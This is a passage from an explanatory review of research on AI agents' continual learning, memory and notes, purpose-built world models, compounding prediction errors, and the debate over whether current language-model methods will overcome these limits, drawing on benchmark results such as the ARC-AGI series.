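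Google's Nested Learning, also from 2025, treats a network as a set of parts that learn at different speeds. Some change with almost every input and others only rarely, so new information doesn't immediately overwrite old knowledge. Google tested the idea on small language models, so it's unclear how well it would work in a leading one.

All these methods make new knowledge available without searching through files, and the knowledge may apply beyond the case that produced it. But this knowledge is hard to inspect or remove. Even in the two-weight unit, the solution to Task A lies in the sum of both weights, so deleting it requires changing a weight that Task B might need. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* also cites evidence that successfully correcting one fact can make a model worse at unrelated things.

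### Notes, skills and stored routes

The alternative is to leave the weights unchanged and have the harness save experience as text, database entries or programs. Developers often call a saved procedure a skill. People can read, correct and delete these records, and the collection can grow without a larger model.

What an agent should store is less obvious. *Actions Should Earn Their Credit* (Sun, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes EARN, a system for agents that attempt the same task many times, such as a text adventure. After each attempt, EARN gives numerical credit to the actions that led to a higher score. An action gets less credit if it only leads to a score the agent has already reached repeatedly. An agent that always finds the key and opens the first door, but never gets further, is therefore more likely to try something else. The credits change how likely the agent is to choose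 each action the language model suggests, without changing the model's weights.

EARN also saves a successful sequence of actions. In the last few attempts, it repeats the sequence as long as each situation matches the record. In 31 of 33 settings, EARN's average score over the final four attempts was the best, or tied for the best, among the systems that Sun and colleagues compared. In those attempts at the text adventures, repeating the saved actions replaced 79–86% of the calls that would have asked the model for possible actions.

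A stored sequence of this kind is a policy for one task rather than a world model, and EARN has to stop using it as soon as the situation changes.

An agent can also forget how to do a task when its files change, even if its weights stay the same. As its store of notes grows, a search may no longer find an old one. *Harness Continual Learning* (Kang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a new note can also change which evidence the agent retrieves for an old task, and that a revised skill can break a procedure that used to work.

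To limit this, Kang and colleagues built a system that tests each proposed change to the harness on a sample of earlier successes. They used it with a fixed nine-billion-parameter model on six types of simulated household task. The average success rate was 47.1% when the harness never changed. Accepting changes regardless of earlier successes raised it to 63.0%, but performance on earlier tasks dropped by an average of 10.9% from its best level. Rejecting any change that broke a sampled success reduced that drop to 2.6%, with an average success rate of 61.7%. Some forgetting remained, presumably because a sample can't cover everything the agent could do before.

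This is a useful demonstration of the trade-off, but the system's lead over its rivals is small. Kang and colleagues give 55.6% as the best success rate among the other methods, but in their own results MemRL reached 60.7%, with forgetting of only 1.8%.

### The Continual Learning Exam

The most realistic test of agents that keep notes is the benchmark in *Continual Learning Exam* (Zhao, Tu and colleagues, October 2026). More than 50 professionals wrote its 120 tasks, which come from 89 occupations. Each task has five assignments, or levels, for the same imaginary employer, and later levels draw on the results of earlier ones.

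In one task, the agent works for a company whose chip contains an old version of an open-source processor design. It has to

1. compare the old design with the latest one and list the corrections that affect the company;
2. find out how far a faulty counter on the chip is off;
3. adapt the corrections to the old design;
4. show which security corrections matter;
5. write a notice for customers about faults in chips they have already bought.

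The agent needs the list from level 1 again at levels 2 and 4, and the corrections from level 3 have to keep working at level 4.

The agents work with 19 simulated applications, such as email and file storage, and nearly 24,000 real files. A level has about 27 criteria on average, and the agent must meet all of them to reach the next. If it fails, the task ends and the remaining levels count as failures. Each agent goes through all 120 tasks in the same order with fixed weights, and its harness can carry notes and skills from one task to the next. In Trial 1, the agent can submit its work once per level. In Trial 2, an agent that fails learns which category of criteria it failed and can submit a corrected version.

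Zhao and colleagues tested 17 combinations of model and harness. The best, Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code harness, completed 42.2% of the levels in Trial 1 and 47.7% in Trial 2. It finished all five levels in 28 of the 120 tasks in Trial 2. GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex completed 27.8% and 33.2% of the levels. The median gain from Trial 1 to Trial 2 was 5.3 percentage points. The choice of harness made a larger difference. Six models completed an average of 28.2% of levels in Trial 2 with Hermes-Agent, compared with 16.8% with OpenClaw.

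These results show that the agents struggle with long professional tasks, but they don't show how much the agents learned. An agent that learned nothing and had a constant 75% chance of passing each level would have had almost the same results as Opus 5:

| Share of the 120 tasks in which the agent passed | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, Trial 1 | 79.2% | 49.2% | 37.5% | 25.0% | 20.0% |
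| Opus 5, Trial 2 | 85.8% | 56.7% | 39.2% | 33.3% | 23.3% |
| Constant 75% chance per level | 75.0% | 56.3% | 42.2% | 31.6% | 23.7% |

This doesn't prove that Opus 5 learned nothing either. The average number of criteria rises steadily from about 19 at level 1 to 37 at level 5, so a flat pass rate could hide some learning. But the agent reaches the later levels only in tasks that have gone well so far, which would tend to raise the pass rate at those levels even without learning. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that measuring the effect of retained knowledge would require a comparison with agents whose notes are wiped before each task, but they didn't run one.

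The grading adds some uncertainty. An AI grader agreed with human graders on 96.9% of individual criteria in a sample, but a single wrong verdict is enough to fail a level. The exam also didn't test GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5.

### What happens when researchers remove the memory

Two other studies did compare agents with and without memory. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) introduces 20 text games with hidden rules that general knowledge doesn't reveal. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player get promoted and hard work doesn't. An agent plays each game five times, or ten if the game is especially difficult. Improvement is the agent's average score in the last two or three attempts minus its average in the first two or three.

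| What the agent keeps between attempts | Kimi K3, average score | Kimi K3, improvement | Opus 5, average score | Opus 5, improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 31.9 | +0.3 | 36.6 | −5.1 |
| The full record | 48.0 | +16.9 | 48.2 | +11.4 |
| Written lessons (Reflexion) | 40.4 | +14.8 | 48.8 | +11.6 |
| Revised instructions (EvoTest) | 48.0 | +1.8 | 51.3 | +9.4 |
| Procedures from successes (AWM) | 37.0 | +4.8 | 37.8 | +0.7 |

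The agents didn't improve without memory but improved a great deal when they had a full record of earlier attempts, so they can learn new rules from experience while their weights stay fixed.

Li and colleagues argue that full records can work better than summaries because a summary may turn weak evidence into a firm rule. In a game about making gems, one combination of ingredients failed, and EvoTest then instructed the agent to avoid many others, including one that would have worked. The scores support this argument for Kimi K3 but not for Opus 5, which had a higher average with EvoTest or Reflexion than with the full record.

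More flexible harnesses did better than any of these methods. In Claude Code, Opus 5 averaged 62.3, and its best scores averaged 81.8. Li and colleagues emphasise that the top human player did better, with a best score of 84.3. But they picked that player separately for each game from 21 to 30 students, and these top players averaged only 53.5 over all their attempts, so the agent was more consistent.

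The agents also had to apply what they remembered to new situations. When the characters or layout changed between attempts but the rules didn't, Claude Sonnet 5's rate of improvement fell from 4.9 to 2.2 points per attempt, while Opus 5's fell only from 4.1 to 3.5. In an office game, Opus 5 applied a rule it had learned from earlier bosses to new ones, but Sonnet 5 tested each boss's preferences again. Some agents remembered which menu position had worked but not why, and chose it again after the menu had changed.

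Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) studied longer work in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*. Their agents built prediction models for series of three to five related datasets, with 30 minutes for each dataset. One version of each agent kept its session and files throughout the series, and the other started afresh with every dataset.

The main measure was the quality of the agent's best solution so far, averaged over the 30 minutes. Quality counted as zero until the agent had a valid solution. An agent that finds a solution worth 80 points after 3 minutes and never improves it gets 72. If it needs 12 minutes to find the same solution, it gets 48.

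On this measure, memory helped all five agents, by between 3.0 points (GPT-5.4) and 21.3 points (Kimi K3). It had much less effect on the final solutions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 7.6 points, but the other four agents' results changed by less than one point, and Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly worse. Memory mostly helped the agents reach a first valid solution sooner, and agents without it had largely caught up by the deadline. Most of these comparisons rest on a single pair of runs, so the small differences are unreliable.

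Qin and colleagues also gave fresh agents written summaries from earlier tasks, either in the same series or in an unrelated one. For Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, unrelated summaries improved the final result about as much as relevant ones. These agents may have benefited more from general advice about how to run experiments than from knowledge about the data. Very specific summaries sometimes did harm, because they led Sonnet 4.6 to stick with a weaker type of model.

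### Can notes replace changes to the weights?

*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* argues that agents can keep learning without weight updates by using memory outside the model. Long context windows are a simpler version of this idea. If a window could hold everything an agent had observed, in-context learning might be enough. By contrast, Dohare and colleagues' research and OaK are both based on the assumption that the network itself should keep learning.

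Long context windows alone are unlikely to solve the retention problem. Models tend to use information less reliably as the window fills up, and the agent has to process its whole history repeatedly. When Li and colleagues gave Kimi K3 the full record of its games, it processed more than twice as much input as it did with a harness that let it look things up.

A note can hold anything that can be put into words and that the model can understand, such as a hidden rule, a customer's preference or the fact that the bedroom door opens only 70% of the time. Such facts are better kept in notes than in weights, where they are hard to correct. When such notes fail, it is often because of how the agent uses them. In another of Li and colleagues' games, Opus 5 correctly stated which guests couldn't stay in which rooms, then gave away the only room that was safe for a later guest. Having the rule in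 its weights might not have prevented this mistake.

Notes are much less suited to skills that nobody can fully describe. AlphaZero's judgment of chess positions is spread over millions of weights that it adjusted during millions of games. A person can read many chess manuals and still play badly, and a language model with AlphaZero's advice in its context window would probably have the same difficulty. Someone who has worked in a hospital for a year has thousands of small expectations about which symptoms and test results belong together, and could write down only a fraction of them. The agent also has to realise that a note is relevant before it can look it up, whereas knowledge in the weights can influence every prediction. (It doesn't always do so. The leading models of 2025 had certainly learned Newton's law, but they didn't recognise where it applied.)

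An agent can get around part of this limit because its files can contain programs as well as text. Qin and colleagues' agents trained prediction models as part of their work. An agent could likewise train a small network to recognise faulty parts, save it as a tool and use it for years without changing its own weights. But like an added module, the tool improves only one skill, and the agent's other abilities don't benefit from what the tool has learned.

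Notes therefore seem to be enough for much of what an agent needs to know about a particular workplace, but probably not for expertise that takes long practice. None of the tests described here directly compared notes with training, since all of them kept the agents' weights fixed. A direct test would train one copy of a model on a period of experience, give another copy notes from the same period, and compare their work on new tasks in that domain and in others.

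## Do purpose-built world models let agents act in more domains?

If a language model has a world model, it is a by-product of training for something else. Some researchers instead build world models on purpose, as Ha and Schmidhuber did. They hope that an agent's knowledge of how things behave will carry over to new domains better than its learned ways of acting do.

The algorithm that builds such a model may work in almost any domain but need to train a new model from scratch in each one, as AlphaZero does for each game. An agent in an unfamiliar office or kitchen doesn't have time for that, so it needs a trained model that can apply what it learned in other domains.

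### Practice inside a compressed prediction

The best-known general algorithm is DreamerV3, which Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) describe in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*. It repeats the following cycle:

1. The agent acts in the real environment and stores what it observed, did and earned.
2. An encoder compresses each observation, such as a video frame, into a short code.
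3. The world model learns to predict the next code from earlier codes and actions, without seeing the next frame. It also predicts the reward and whether the episode will continue.
4. Starting from a stored situation, the world model and a policy network, the actor, generate an imagined sequence of 16 steps.
5. Another network, the critic, estimates how much reward would follow after that. Training then makes the actor's choices more likely if they led to more reward than the critic expected.

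In the real environment, the agent acts without planning ahead, using the actor it has already trained inside the world model. Ha and Schmidhuber trained their world model on random play recorded once, whereas Dreamer keeps collecting experience with its latest actor. If that actor exploits an error in the world model, the next real attempts will probably expose the error, and the model can learn from them.

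RL algorithms usually need an expert to adjust their settings for every new domain, partly because rewards differ so much in size. Dreamer's networks therefore predict a compressed version of large numbers:

symlog(x) = sign(x) × ln(|x| + 1).

Dreamer rescales rewards so that 10 becomes 2.4 and 10,000 becomes 9.2, which lets the same settings work for both. With one configuration, it outperformed specialised methods on more than 150 tasks in eight domains, including Atari games and simulated robots. It was also the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human data or training on a sequence of easier tasks.

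But these agents were trained separately. The weights of the agent that found the diamonds were of no use in an Atari game, and Hafner and colleagues left training one world model for many domains to future work.

Dreamer 4, the agent presented in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025), learned to get diamonds in Minecraft without playing the game during training. It first learned to predict recorded gameplay, then to imitate the recorded players' actions and predict rewards for several tasks. Finally, it improved its policy by RL inside its own predictions. Reaching a diamond takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, and Dreamer 4 was the first agent to do it from recordings alone. It used a hundredth of the data of VPT, an earlier OpenAI agent that couldn't reach a diamond this way. However, Dreamer 4 succeeded in fewer than 1% of its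 attempts.

In this design, the part of the network that predicts the next frame receives no information about the agent's current task, which matters for any world model that has to serve several tasks. With that information, it might learn to predict diamonds whenever the task is to find them, whatever the agent does. Without it, the predictions have to depend on the agent's actions.

Dreamer 4 also learned about Minecraft mostly from video without a record of the keys pressed, and needed only a small amount of video with one. Hafner and colleagues suggest that a later system could learn general knowledge from web videos in the same way, but the agent they tested had learned only Minecraft.

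### Features instead of pixels

Dreamer's codes must contain enough information to reconstruct the picture. Yann LeCun's joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) drops this requirement, so it can leave out more detail. During training, the software hides part of a video. One network turns the visible part into a list of numbers, called features, and another predicts the features of the hidden part. Zidan and colleagues explain that the model can then concentrate on what is predictable and relevant.

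The network could make prediction trivial by giving every video the same features. JEPA models avoid this by training the predictor to match features from a slowly changing copy of the network.

*V-JEPA 2* (2025), from Meta, applies this method to more than a million hours of internet video. The model recognised movements with 77.3% accuracy on a standard test. But video alone doesn't show what a robot's commands will do, so the researchers trained the model further on less than 62 hours of robot recordings, which had no task labels or rewards.

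To use the model, a person gives the robot a photograph of the desired result, such as a cup on a plate. The software predicts the features that would result from each of many short sequences of arm movements, then picks the sequence whose predicted features are closest to those of the photograph. The robot carries out the first movement, and the software makes a new plan from a new camera image. Because the software plans the movements this way, the robot needs no policy for cups or plates.

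The researchers tried this on robot arms in two laboratories without collecting any training data there, and the arms could pick up and place objects. Meta reported success rates of 65–80% for unfamiliar objects in new settings. The trained model transferred to new settings, which the DreamerV3 work did not attempt. But the test was narrow, with one type of arm, simple tasks and a photograph of the desired result. Zhu points out that a generalist agent should ideally also cope with a change of body, such as different sensors and joints.

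### Playable video

Genie 3, which Google DeepMind presented in August 2025, covers far more kinds of scene. The model generates a scene from a user's typed description and responds as the user moves through it, producing 24 frames per second. According to DeepMind, the scene stays consistent for a few minutes.

A world model trained on video has to predict how actions change the picture, but most videos don't include a record of those actions. The first Genie, from 2024, solved this for videos of simple platform games. One network compared successive frames and summarised the change as one of eight codes. A second network predicted the next frame from the earlier frames and this code. Eight codes can't describe a whole picture, so they came to represent the player's actions, such as jumping or moving right.

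Agents can practise in generated scenes. DeepMind has already placed agents in Genie 3's scenes and asked them to reach goals. Hafner and colleagues, whose Dreamer 4 is a rival approach, object that models like Genie 3 still have trouble simulating the precise physics of objects and the rules of games, which limits how much an agent can learn in them. They also note that such models often need many processors to run one scene in real time, whereas Dreamer 4 needs only one. Dreamer 4 represents its world more accurately than Genie 3, but that world is a single game, while Genie 3 covers a huge variety of places. No published model yet combines Genie 3's range with the accuracy that long tasks require.

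### Unseen games and unseen homes

DeepMind's SIMA 2, from November 2025, is an agent for three-dimensional video games. It sees the screen, receives instructions in ordinary language and operates a virtual keyboard and mouse. In the games it had trained on, it roughly doubled the 31% success rate of the first SIMA. DeepMind also tested it in two games it hadn't trained on, the Viking survival game ASKA and a research version of Minecraft. It did better in these than the first SIMA but still failed many tasks.

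In April 2025, the company Physical Intelligence presented π0.5, a robot control model, and tested it by having it tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that weren't in its training data. About 400 hours of that data came from mobile robots doing household work, and the rest came from other robots and the web. The developers also varied the number of homes used in training. With about 100 homes, the robot did nearly as well in a new home as a version trained in the test homes themselves. This suggests that the robot had learned more than the layouts of its training homes, although the test covered only homes.

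Neither SIMA 2 nor π0.5 depends on a purpose-built world model. SIMA 2 runs on Gemini, Google's general language and image model. π0.5 starts from a similar model and predicts the next sub-task and the movements for it, without first predicting what the room will look like afterwards. Broad pretraining and practice in many environments let both follow instructions in unfamiliar places. V-JEPA 2 did something comparable on a table top with much less robot data. Robot data is expensive, so needing less of it may be the greater advantage of world models. Nobody has compared the approaches in the same unfamiliar homes.

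### Language models that simulate text

Many agents work with text, such as command output or web pages, so a language model can serve as the world model by predicting the environment's response to each action.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Word to World*, trained small language models to do this, using recordings of GPT-4o acting in several text environments. They recorded it 40,000 times in most environments and 70,000 times in an online shop. They then measured how often the simulators predicted the environment's next response exactly. They also let agents complete whole tasks inside the simulator, repeated the same actions in the real environment, and divided the resulting success rate by the rate for agents that had worked in the real environment from the start. A ratio of 1 means that actions chosen in the simulator succeeded as often in the real environment as actions chosen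 there.

| Environment | Exact predictions | Ratio, average of seven agents |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household) | 99.9% | 0.96 |
| SciWorld (science laboratory) | 98.6% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 70.6% | 0.92 |
| WebShop (online shop) | 79.1% | 0.67 |

The figure for text adventures understates the simulator's accuracy, because a correct description in different words counts as wrong. The shop is harder because a simulator can't predict what a real search engine will return, though it can learn the rules of a household. When Li and colleagues supplied real search results at the start, the ratio for GPT-4o rose from 0.56 to nearly 1.

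A simulator also has to be trained on the kinds of action that an agent will take. One simulator of the science laboratory was trained only on recordings of GPT-4o. When the weaker GPT-4o-mini used it, the ratio was 0.49, presumably because a weak agent makes mistakes that GPT-4o seldom makes. Training a simulator on the same number of recordings from four agents raised GPT-4o-mini's ratio to 0.81. But the ratio for Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 0.87 to 0.75, even though Claude was one of the four agents.

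Some evidence suggests that one simulator can serve several domains. The household simulator remained useful in types of room it hadn't been trained on. When Li and colleagues trained a single model on equal amounts of data from several environments, it usually predicted better than models trained on one environment. The exception was a collection of software tools whose responses had little in common with those of the other environments.

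*Qwen-AgentWorld*, from the Chinese company Alibaba, extends the idea to seven domains, including web search, software engineering and Android phones, using more than ten million recordings. An AI judge scores each prediction against the real response. The larger model scored 58.7 out of 100, slightly more than GPT-5.4's 58.3, although GPT-5.4 had no special training as a simulator. Web search was again the weakest domain, at 37.8.

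The developers also used RL to train a model to simulate only a command-line terminal. Its score for the terminal rose by 14.2 points, and its scores for software engineering and web search rose by more than 11 points each. These gains in the other two domains are far larger than those Xi and colleagues found when they trained agents to act. But they began within ten training steps, and the model had no earlier training as a simulator, so it may have learned mainly what a faithful response looks like and less about how environments work.

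Agents can then practise in the simulator. In one experiment, the simulator generated fictional worlds, such as a future in which 430 people have moved to Mars, and search results to match. An agent can't answer questions about such a world from memory, so it has to learn to search. After this practice, an agent's score for collecting information from the real web rose from 34.0 to 50.3. An identical agent that practised with a live search engine reached 45.6.

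The invented worlds may not deserve all the credit. The developers had told the simulator to leave full answers out of its search results, and the agent learned to open more pages. A real search engine with the same restriction might have taught the same lesson. For tasks with software tools, practice in the simulator without such instructions lowered one test score from 32.4 to 31.5, while practice with them raised it to 36.1. People therefore still have to work out which situations an agent needs to practise in each domain, even if they no longer have to build the environments. (All these figures are the developer's own.)

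### How small errors grow

Suppose the robot's world model has a 99% chance of predicting each step correctly. The chance that it predicts every step of an n-step plan correctly is 0.99ⁿ, which is 90% for 10 steps and 37% for 100.

The effect on a plan's predicted reward can grow even faster. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Frontier*, give a worst-case limit. If a plan has H steps, each reward is between 0 and R, and the model's reward predictions are off by at most e, then

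error in the predicted total ≤ H × e + ½ × H × (H − 1) × R × d,

where d is the largest error in the probability of what happens next. The square of H appears because an early mistake can spoil everything after it. A wrong prediction at step 1 can affect the rewards at the remaining H − 1 steps, one at step 2 can affect H − 2, and so on.

With R = 1, perfect reward predictions and d = 0.01, the formula gives:

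| Steps in the plan | Chance of no wrong prediction | Largest error in the total reward | As a share of the highest possible reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 0.45 | 4.5% |
| 16 | 85% | 1.2 | 7.5% |
| 50 | 61% | 12.25 | 24.5% |
| 100 | 37% | 49.5 | 49.5% |

Suppose the robot compares two plans of 16 steps. Its world model predicts a reward of 9 for one and 7 for the other. Each prediction could be off by up to 1.2, so the true rewards might be 7.8 and 8.2, and the robot would pick the worse plan. Actual errors are usually below this limit, and many don't affect the choice. But an agent that always takes the plan with the highest predicted reward will tend to pick plans whose rewards its model overestimates, as the controller in Ha and Schmidhuber's Doom experiment did.

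Overall accuracy therefore isn't a reliable guide to whether a world model is good enough. Zhu and colleagues prove that an arbitrarily small error can reverse a choice between two nearly equal plans, and that a model may completely fail to predict an irrelevant detail without affecting the choice. They also prove that it may be impossible to tell from a record of failed attempts whether the world model or the agent's way of choosing was at fault. To find out, somebody has to try the actions the agent rejected.

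Developers limit the damage in several ways. DreamerV3 imagines only 16 steps and leaves the rest to the critic, whose estimates can also be wrong but don't pass through a long chain of predictions. V-JEPA 2's robot makes a new plan after each movement, so every plan starts from what the camera shows. Dreamer 4 adds a little noise to the earlier frames before it predicts the next one, which makes it less sensitive to its own small mistakes. (Noise during training helped the orbit networks for a similar reason.)

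Another option is to replace the predictor with a program. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes language models that simulate an environment themselves from those that write code to simulate it. A program applies a rule the same way at step 100 as at step 1, so it doesn't drift, although any error in the rule persists. Programs suit games and software, which have exact rules, much better than they suit conversations with customers.

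*Dual-Frontier* proposes that an agent should act on a prediction only if the predicted advantage is larger than the possible error, and otherwise collect more evidence. The researchers tested this on tasks that require small language models to call software tools correctly. On one benchmark, Llama-3.1-8B succeeded in 69.1% of tasks by itself. Always following its poor world model reduced this to 22.5%, while using the new rule raised it to 78.1%. The study is still under review, and some of the improvement presumably comes from the additional evidence rather than from better judgment about when to trust a prediction.

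### When a perfect simulator doesn't help

Better predictions help an agent only if it can use them. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) gave agents an exact copy of their environment so they could test actions before taking them, in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*. The tasks included crossing a frozen lake without falling in, finding a place in a house, moving objects with a robot arm and solving Sokoban puzzles.

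| Model | Success without the simulator | Success with it | Cases in which the model used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 47% | 48% | 21% |
| GPT-5-mini | 41% | 43% | 61% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 36% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 37% | 33% | 22% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 35% | 27% | 99.6% |

Most of the nine models did slightly worse with the simulator, and the average results were even worse when the instructions required them to use it. Since the simulator made no errors, the problem must be how the models used it. Some tested one action after another without making progress. Others misread the results, or simulated only the action they already favoured. Qian and colleagues recommend that an agent simulate several possibilities and compare them.

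They also found that agents that consulted the simulator more often succeeded less often. This doesn't prove that consulting it did harm, because an agent is likely to ask for more simulations when a task is difficult. (The paper's most striking figure, that some agents used simulation less than 1% of the time, comes from a different test, in which models answered questions about pictures and could ask a video generator for help. Its videos were sometimes faulty, so ignoring it may have been sensible.)

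The strongest model in the study, GPT-5 from August 2025, benefited in two of the four tasks. Its success rate on the frozen lake task rose from 77% to 89%. GPT-6 Astra's programs for the maze with guards suggest that a newer model can make good use of a simulator, at least one it has built itself.

Simpler uses of a simulator also seem to work. An agent in the online shop can't undo a purchase, so Li and colleagues had agents simulate the checkout first and go ahead only if the simulator predicted success. With up to four such checks, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 29.4% to 33.9% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 61% to 65%. The researchers had decided in advance when to simulate and how to use the result, which Qian and colleagues' agents had decided badly for themselves.

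An agent might learn to make those decisions if its own training included prediction. *Qwen-AgentWorld* took a model that acts as an agent and trained it to predict environments' responses, with no practice in acting. The model then did better on all seven agent benchmarks tested. Its score rose from 33.3% to 39.6% on the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, and from 62.3% to 71.3% on a test of calling software functions, which the prediction training hadn't covered.

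The model's written reasoning suggests how the training helped. In one task, the model had to repair a mail server that rejected messages. Before the training, it assumed that the server decides where to send a message before checking whether the recipient exists, and it ran out of time. After the training, it predicted that the obvious change would fail because the server checks the recipient first, and it changed the right setting instead. The predictions it stated during such tasks were right 78.3% of the time, up from 69.9% before the training.

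This is the best evidence so far that learning to predict environments can make an agent more capable in domains it wasn't trained in. But the developers compared the model only with an earlier version of itself, and Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that any kind of RL might have produced some of the improvement. To separate these effects, the developers would have to train another copy of the earlier version with the same amount of RL on something else, such as mathematics, and compare both models on the same benchmarks.

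## How long are these limits expected to last?

Researchers disagree about how long these limits will last, even when they agree about what today's agents can't do. Some expect more data, computing power and practice environments to remove them. Others think an essential idea is missing. Some limits may be permanent, because any agent is small compared with the world it acts in.

### Why some researchers want a new approach

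LeCun accepts that language models are useful but thinks they can't reach human-level intelligence. According to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), he left Meta to found AMI Labs, which raised a reported $1 billion in its first funding round. At a conference in Paris in July 2026, LeCun argued that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the largest chatbot learns from all the text online.

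He supported this in earlier talks with a calculation. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry roughly 2 million bytes per second, which gives about 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes of visual data. A language model trained on 30 trillion tokens of about three bytes each has received 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes.

Bytes are a poor measure of knowledge, though. Most of what the eye sends repeats what it sent a moment earlier, while a page of text is highly condensed. Children born blind also learn how objects behave. LeCun's argument about cause and effect is stronger. According to Transformer, AMI Labs wants world models that predict the results of actions, including abstract ones such as launching a product in a new market. Supporters suspect that agents fail at long tasks because they lack such a model. Vafa and colleagues' experiments partly support them, since accurate prediction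 of sequences didn't produce a coherent model. But Qian and colleagues' agents made poor use of a perfect simulator, so a better world model might not be enough.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, calls 2012–2020 an age of research and 2020–2025 an age of scaling, in which developers improved models mainly by making them bigger. He thinks models are now so big that the field has to return to research, "just with big computers". His main reason, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, is that models generalise much worse than people do. Before GPT-6 Astra, Andrej Karpathy, another OpenAI co-founder, told Patel that general AI was about a decade away. He based this on several separate weaknesses, including models' inability to remember what a user has taught them, and expected each to take time to fix.

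Several of these researchers have founded companies. Sutskever runs Safe Superintelligence, which has disclosed little about its methods. Chollet and Mike Knoop, the founders of ARC Prize, started Ndea to combine neural networks with a search for programs. David Silver left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, which focuses on reinforcement learning. Their funding shows investors think the alternatives are worth trying, but it isn't evidence that language models will fail. As Transformer points out, language models might reach general intelligence before any of the alternatives is ready.

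### Why the leading developers expect to continue

OpenAI and Anthropic expect their present methods to keep working. Live Science quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as suggesting that people may one day date the creation of general AI to about now, and perhaps to Astra. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic expects that, if the trend so far continues, AI systems in 2027 will manage tasks that take a person weeks.

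Both companies also expect AI to speed up AI research. OpenAI (September 2026), in *Research acceleration*, sets itself the goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028. By Anthropic's own measure, its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. (Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings.)

If AI can do research, the need for new ideas is a weaker objection to present methods, because AI might help find those ideas. How much it can help is uncertain. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' trials were better at engineering than at research judgment. Agents like these would speed up work on a limit that developers already know how to reduce, but would help less with a problem that nobody knows how to approach.

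### How long the first two ARC benchmarks lasted

Both sides can cite the history of Chollet's puzzles. He published the first set, now called ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. Each puzzle typically has three pairs of coloured grids that illustrate a hidden rule, such as "reflect the shape and fill the gap". The solver has two attempts to apply the rule to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that two people who tried the original private puzzles scored 97% and 98%.

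In a post quoted by Willison (2024), Chollet recalls that language models' scores on the ARC-AGI benchmark rose only from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024, although the models had grown much larger. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% within the benchmark's cost limit, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation.

| Benchmark | Released | First high score | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
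| ARC-AGI-1 | November 2019 | 75.7%, o3, December 2024 | 5 years |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 84.6%, Gemini 3 Deep Think, February 2026 | 11 months |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 62.7%, GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | under 6 months |

OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train o3 to reason at length before answering, an advance that Chollet and colleagues consider comparable to the invention of the transformer. So the sceptics were right that larger models alone wouldn't solve the puzzles, but language models were not a dead end. Some of the present dispute is similarly ambiguous. If developers overcome the next limit by training a language model in a new way, LeCun's opponents will call it a success for present methods, and Sutskever could call it one of the new ideas he asked for.

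ARC-AGI-2 kept the format and made the rules harder. The methods that worked best on it were what Chollet and colleagues call refinement loops, in which software proposes many candidate rules, checks each against the example grids, and uses the errors to propose better ones. The company Poetiq built such a loop around Gemini 3 Pro, which raised the model's score from 31% to 54% but also raised the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31. Some commercial models do something similar within their reasoning. On one puzzle from the first set, Gemini 3 Pro used 96 tokens of reasoning, while Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000.

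A few much smaller systems also made progress. CompressARC has only 76,000 parameters and no pretraining. It trains on a single puzzle for about 20 minutes before answering it, and it solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles. Case and Danger used no neural network. Their program searches for the shortest set of rules that explains the example grids, and it scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at a cost of $0.000035 per puzzle. These scores are far below the leaders', but they show that part of the skill doesn't depend on knowledge from the internet.

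### What Chollet has said since Astra

In February 2026, Chollet expected ARC-AGI-3 to last about a year, depending on how directly developers targeted it. A post credited to him, which a commenter copied into a Hacker News thread started by intenex, describes Astra's progress on the benchmark as about twice as fast as he had expected and predicts that the speed of progress will surprise many people. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026), a summary of an article in The Decoder, reports that he has also brought forward his forecast for general AI, but gives no new date.

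In an analysis that Chollet reviewed, ARC Prize accepts that Astra can build causal world models and achieve goals without instructions, the abilities ARC-AGI-3 was designed to test. But Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", as quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

In January, Chollet and colleagues thought that the remaining gap in accuracy on the first two ARC-AGI benchmarks was mainly an engineering problem, while the gap in efficiency required new scientific ideas. Astra has since complicated this distinction by learning the games of ARC-AGI-3 in fewer actions than most people need. At least in those games, it closed the efficiency gap as measured by the amount of experience needed to learn.

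A large gap in energy and money remains. ARC Prize estimates that a person's brain uses about 0.067 cents' worth of electricity per game. Astra's cheapest run cost about $315 per game, about 470,000 times as much. The comparison is very rough because the price of using Astra also covers chips, buildings and OpenAI's profit, but none of these would come close to explaining the whole difference.

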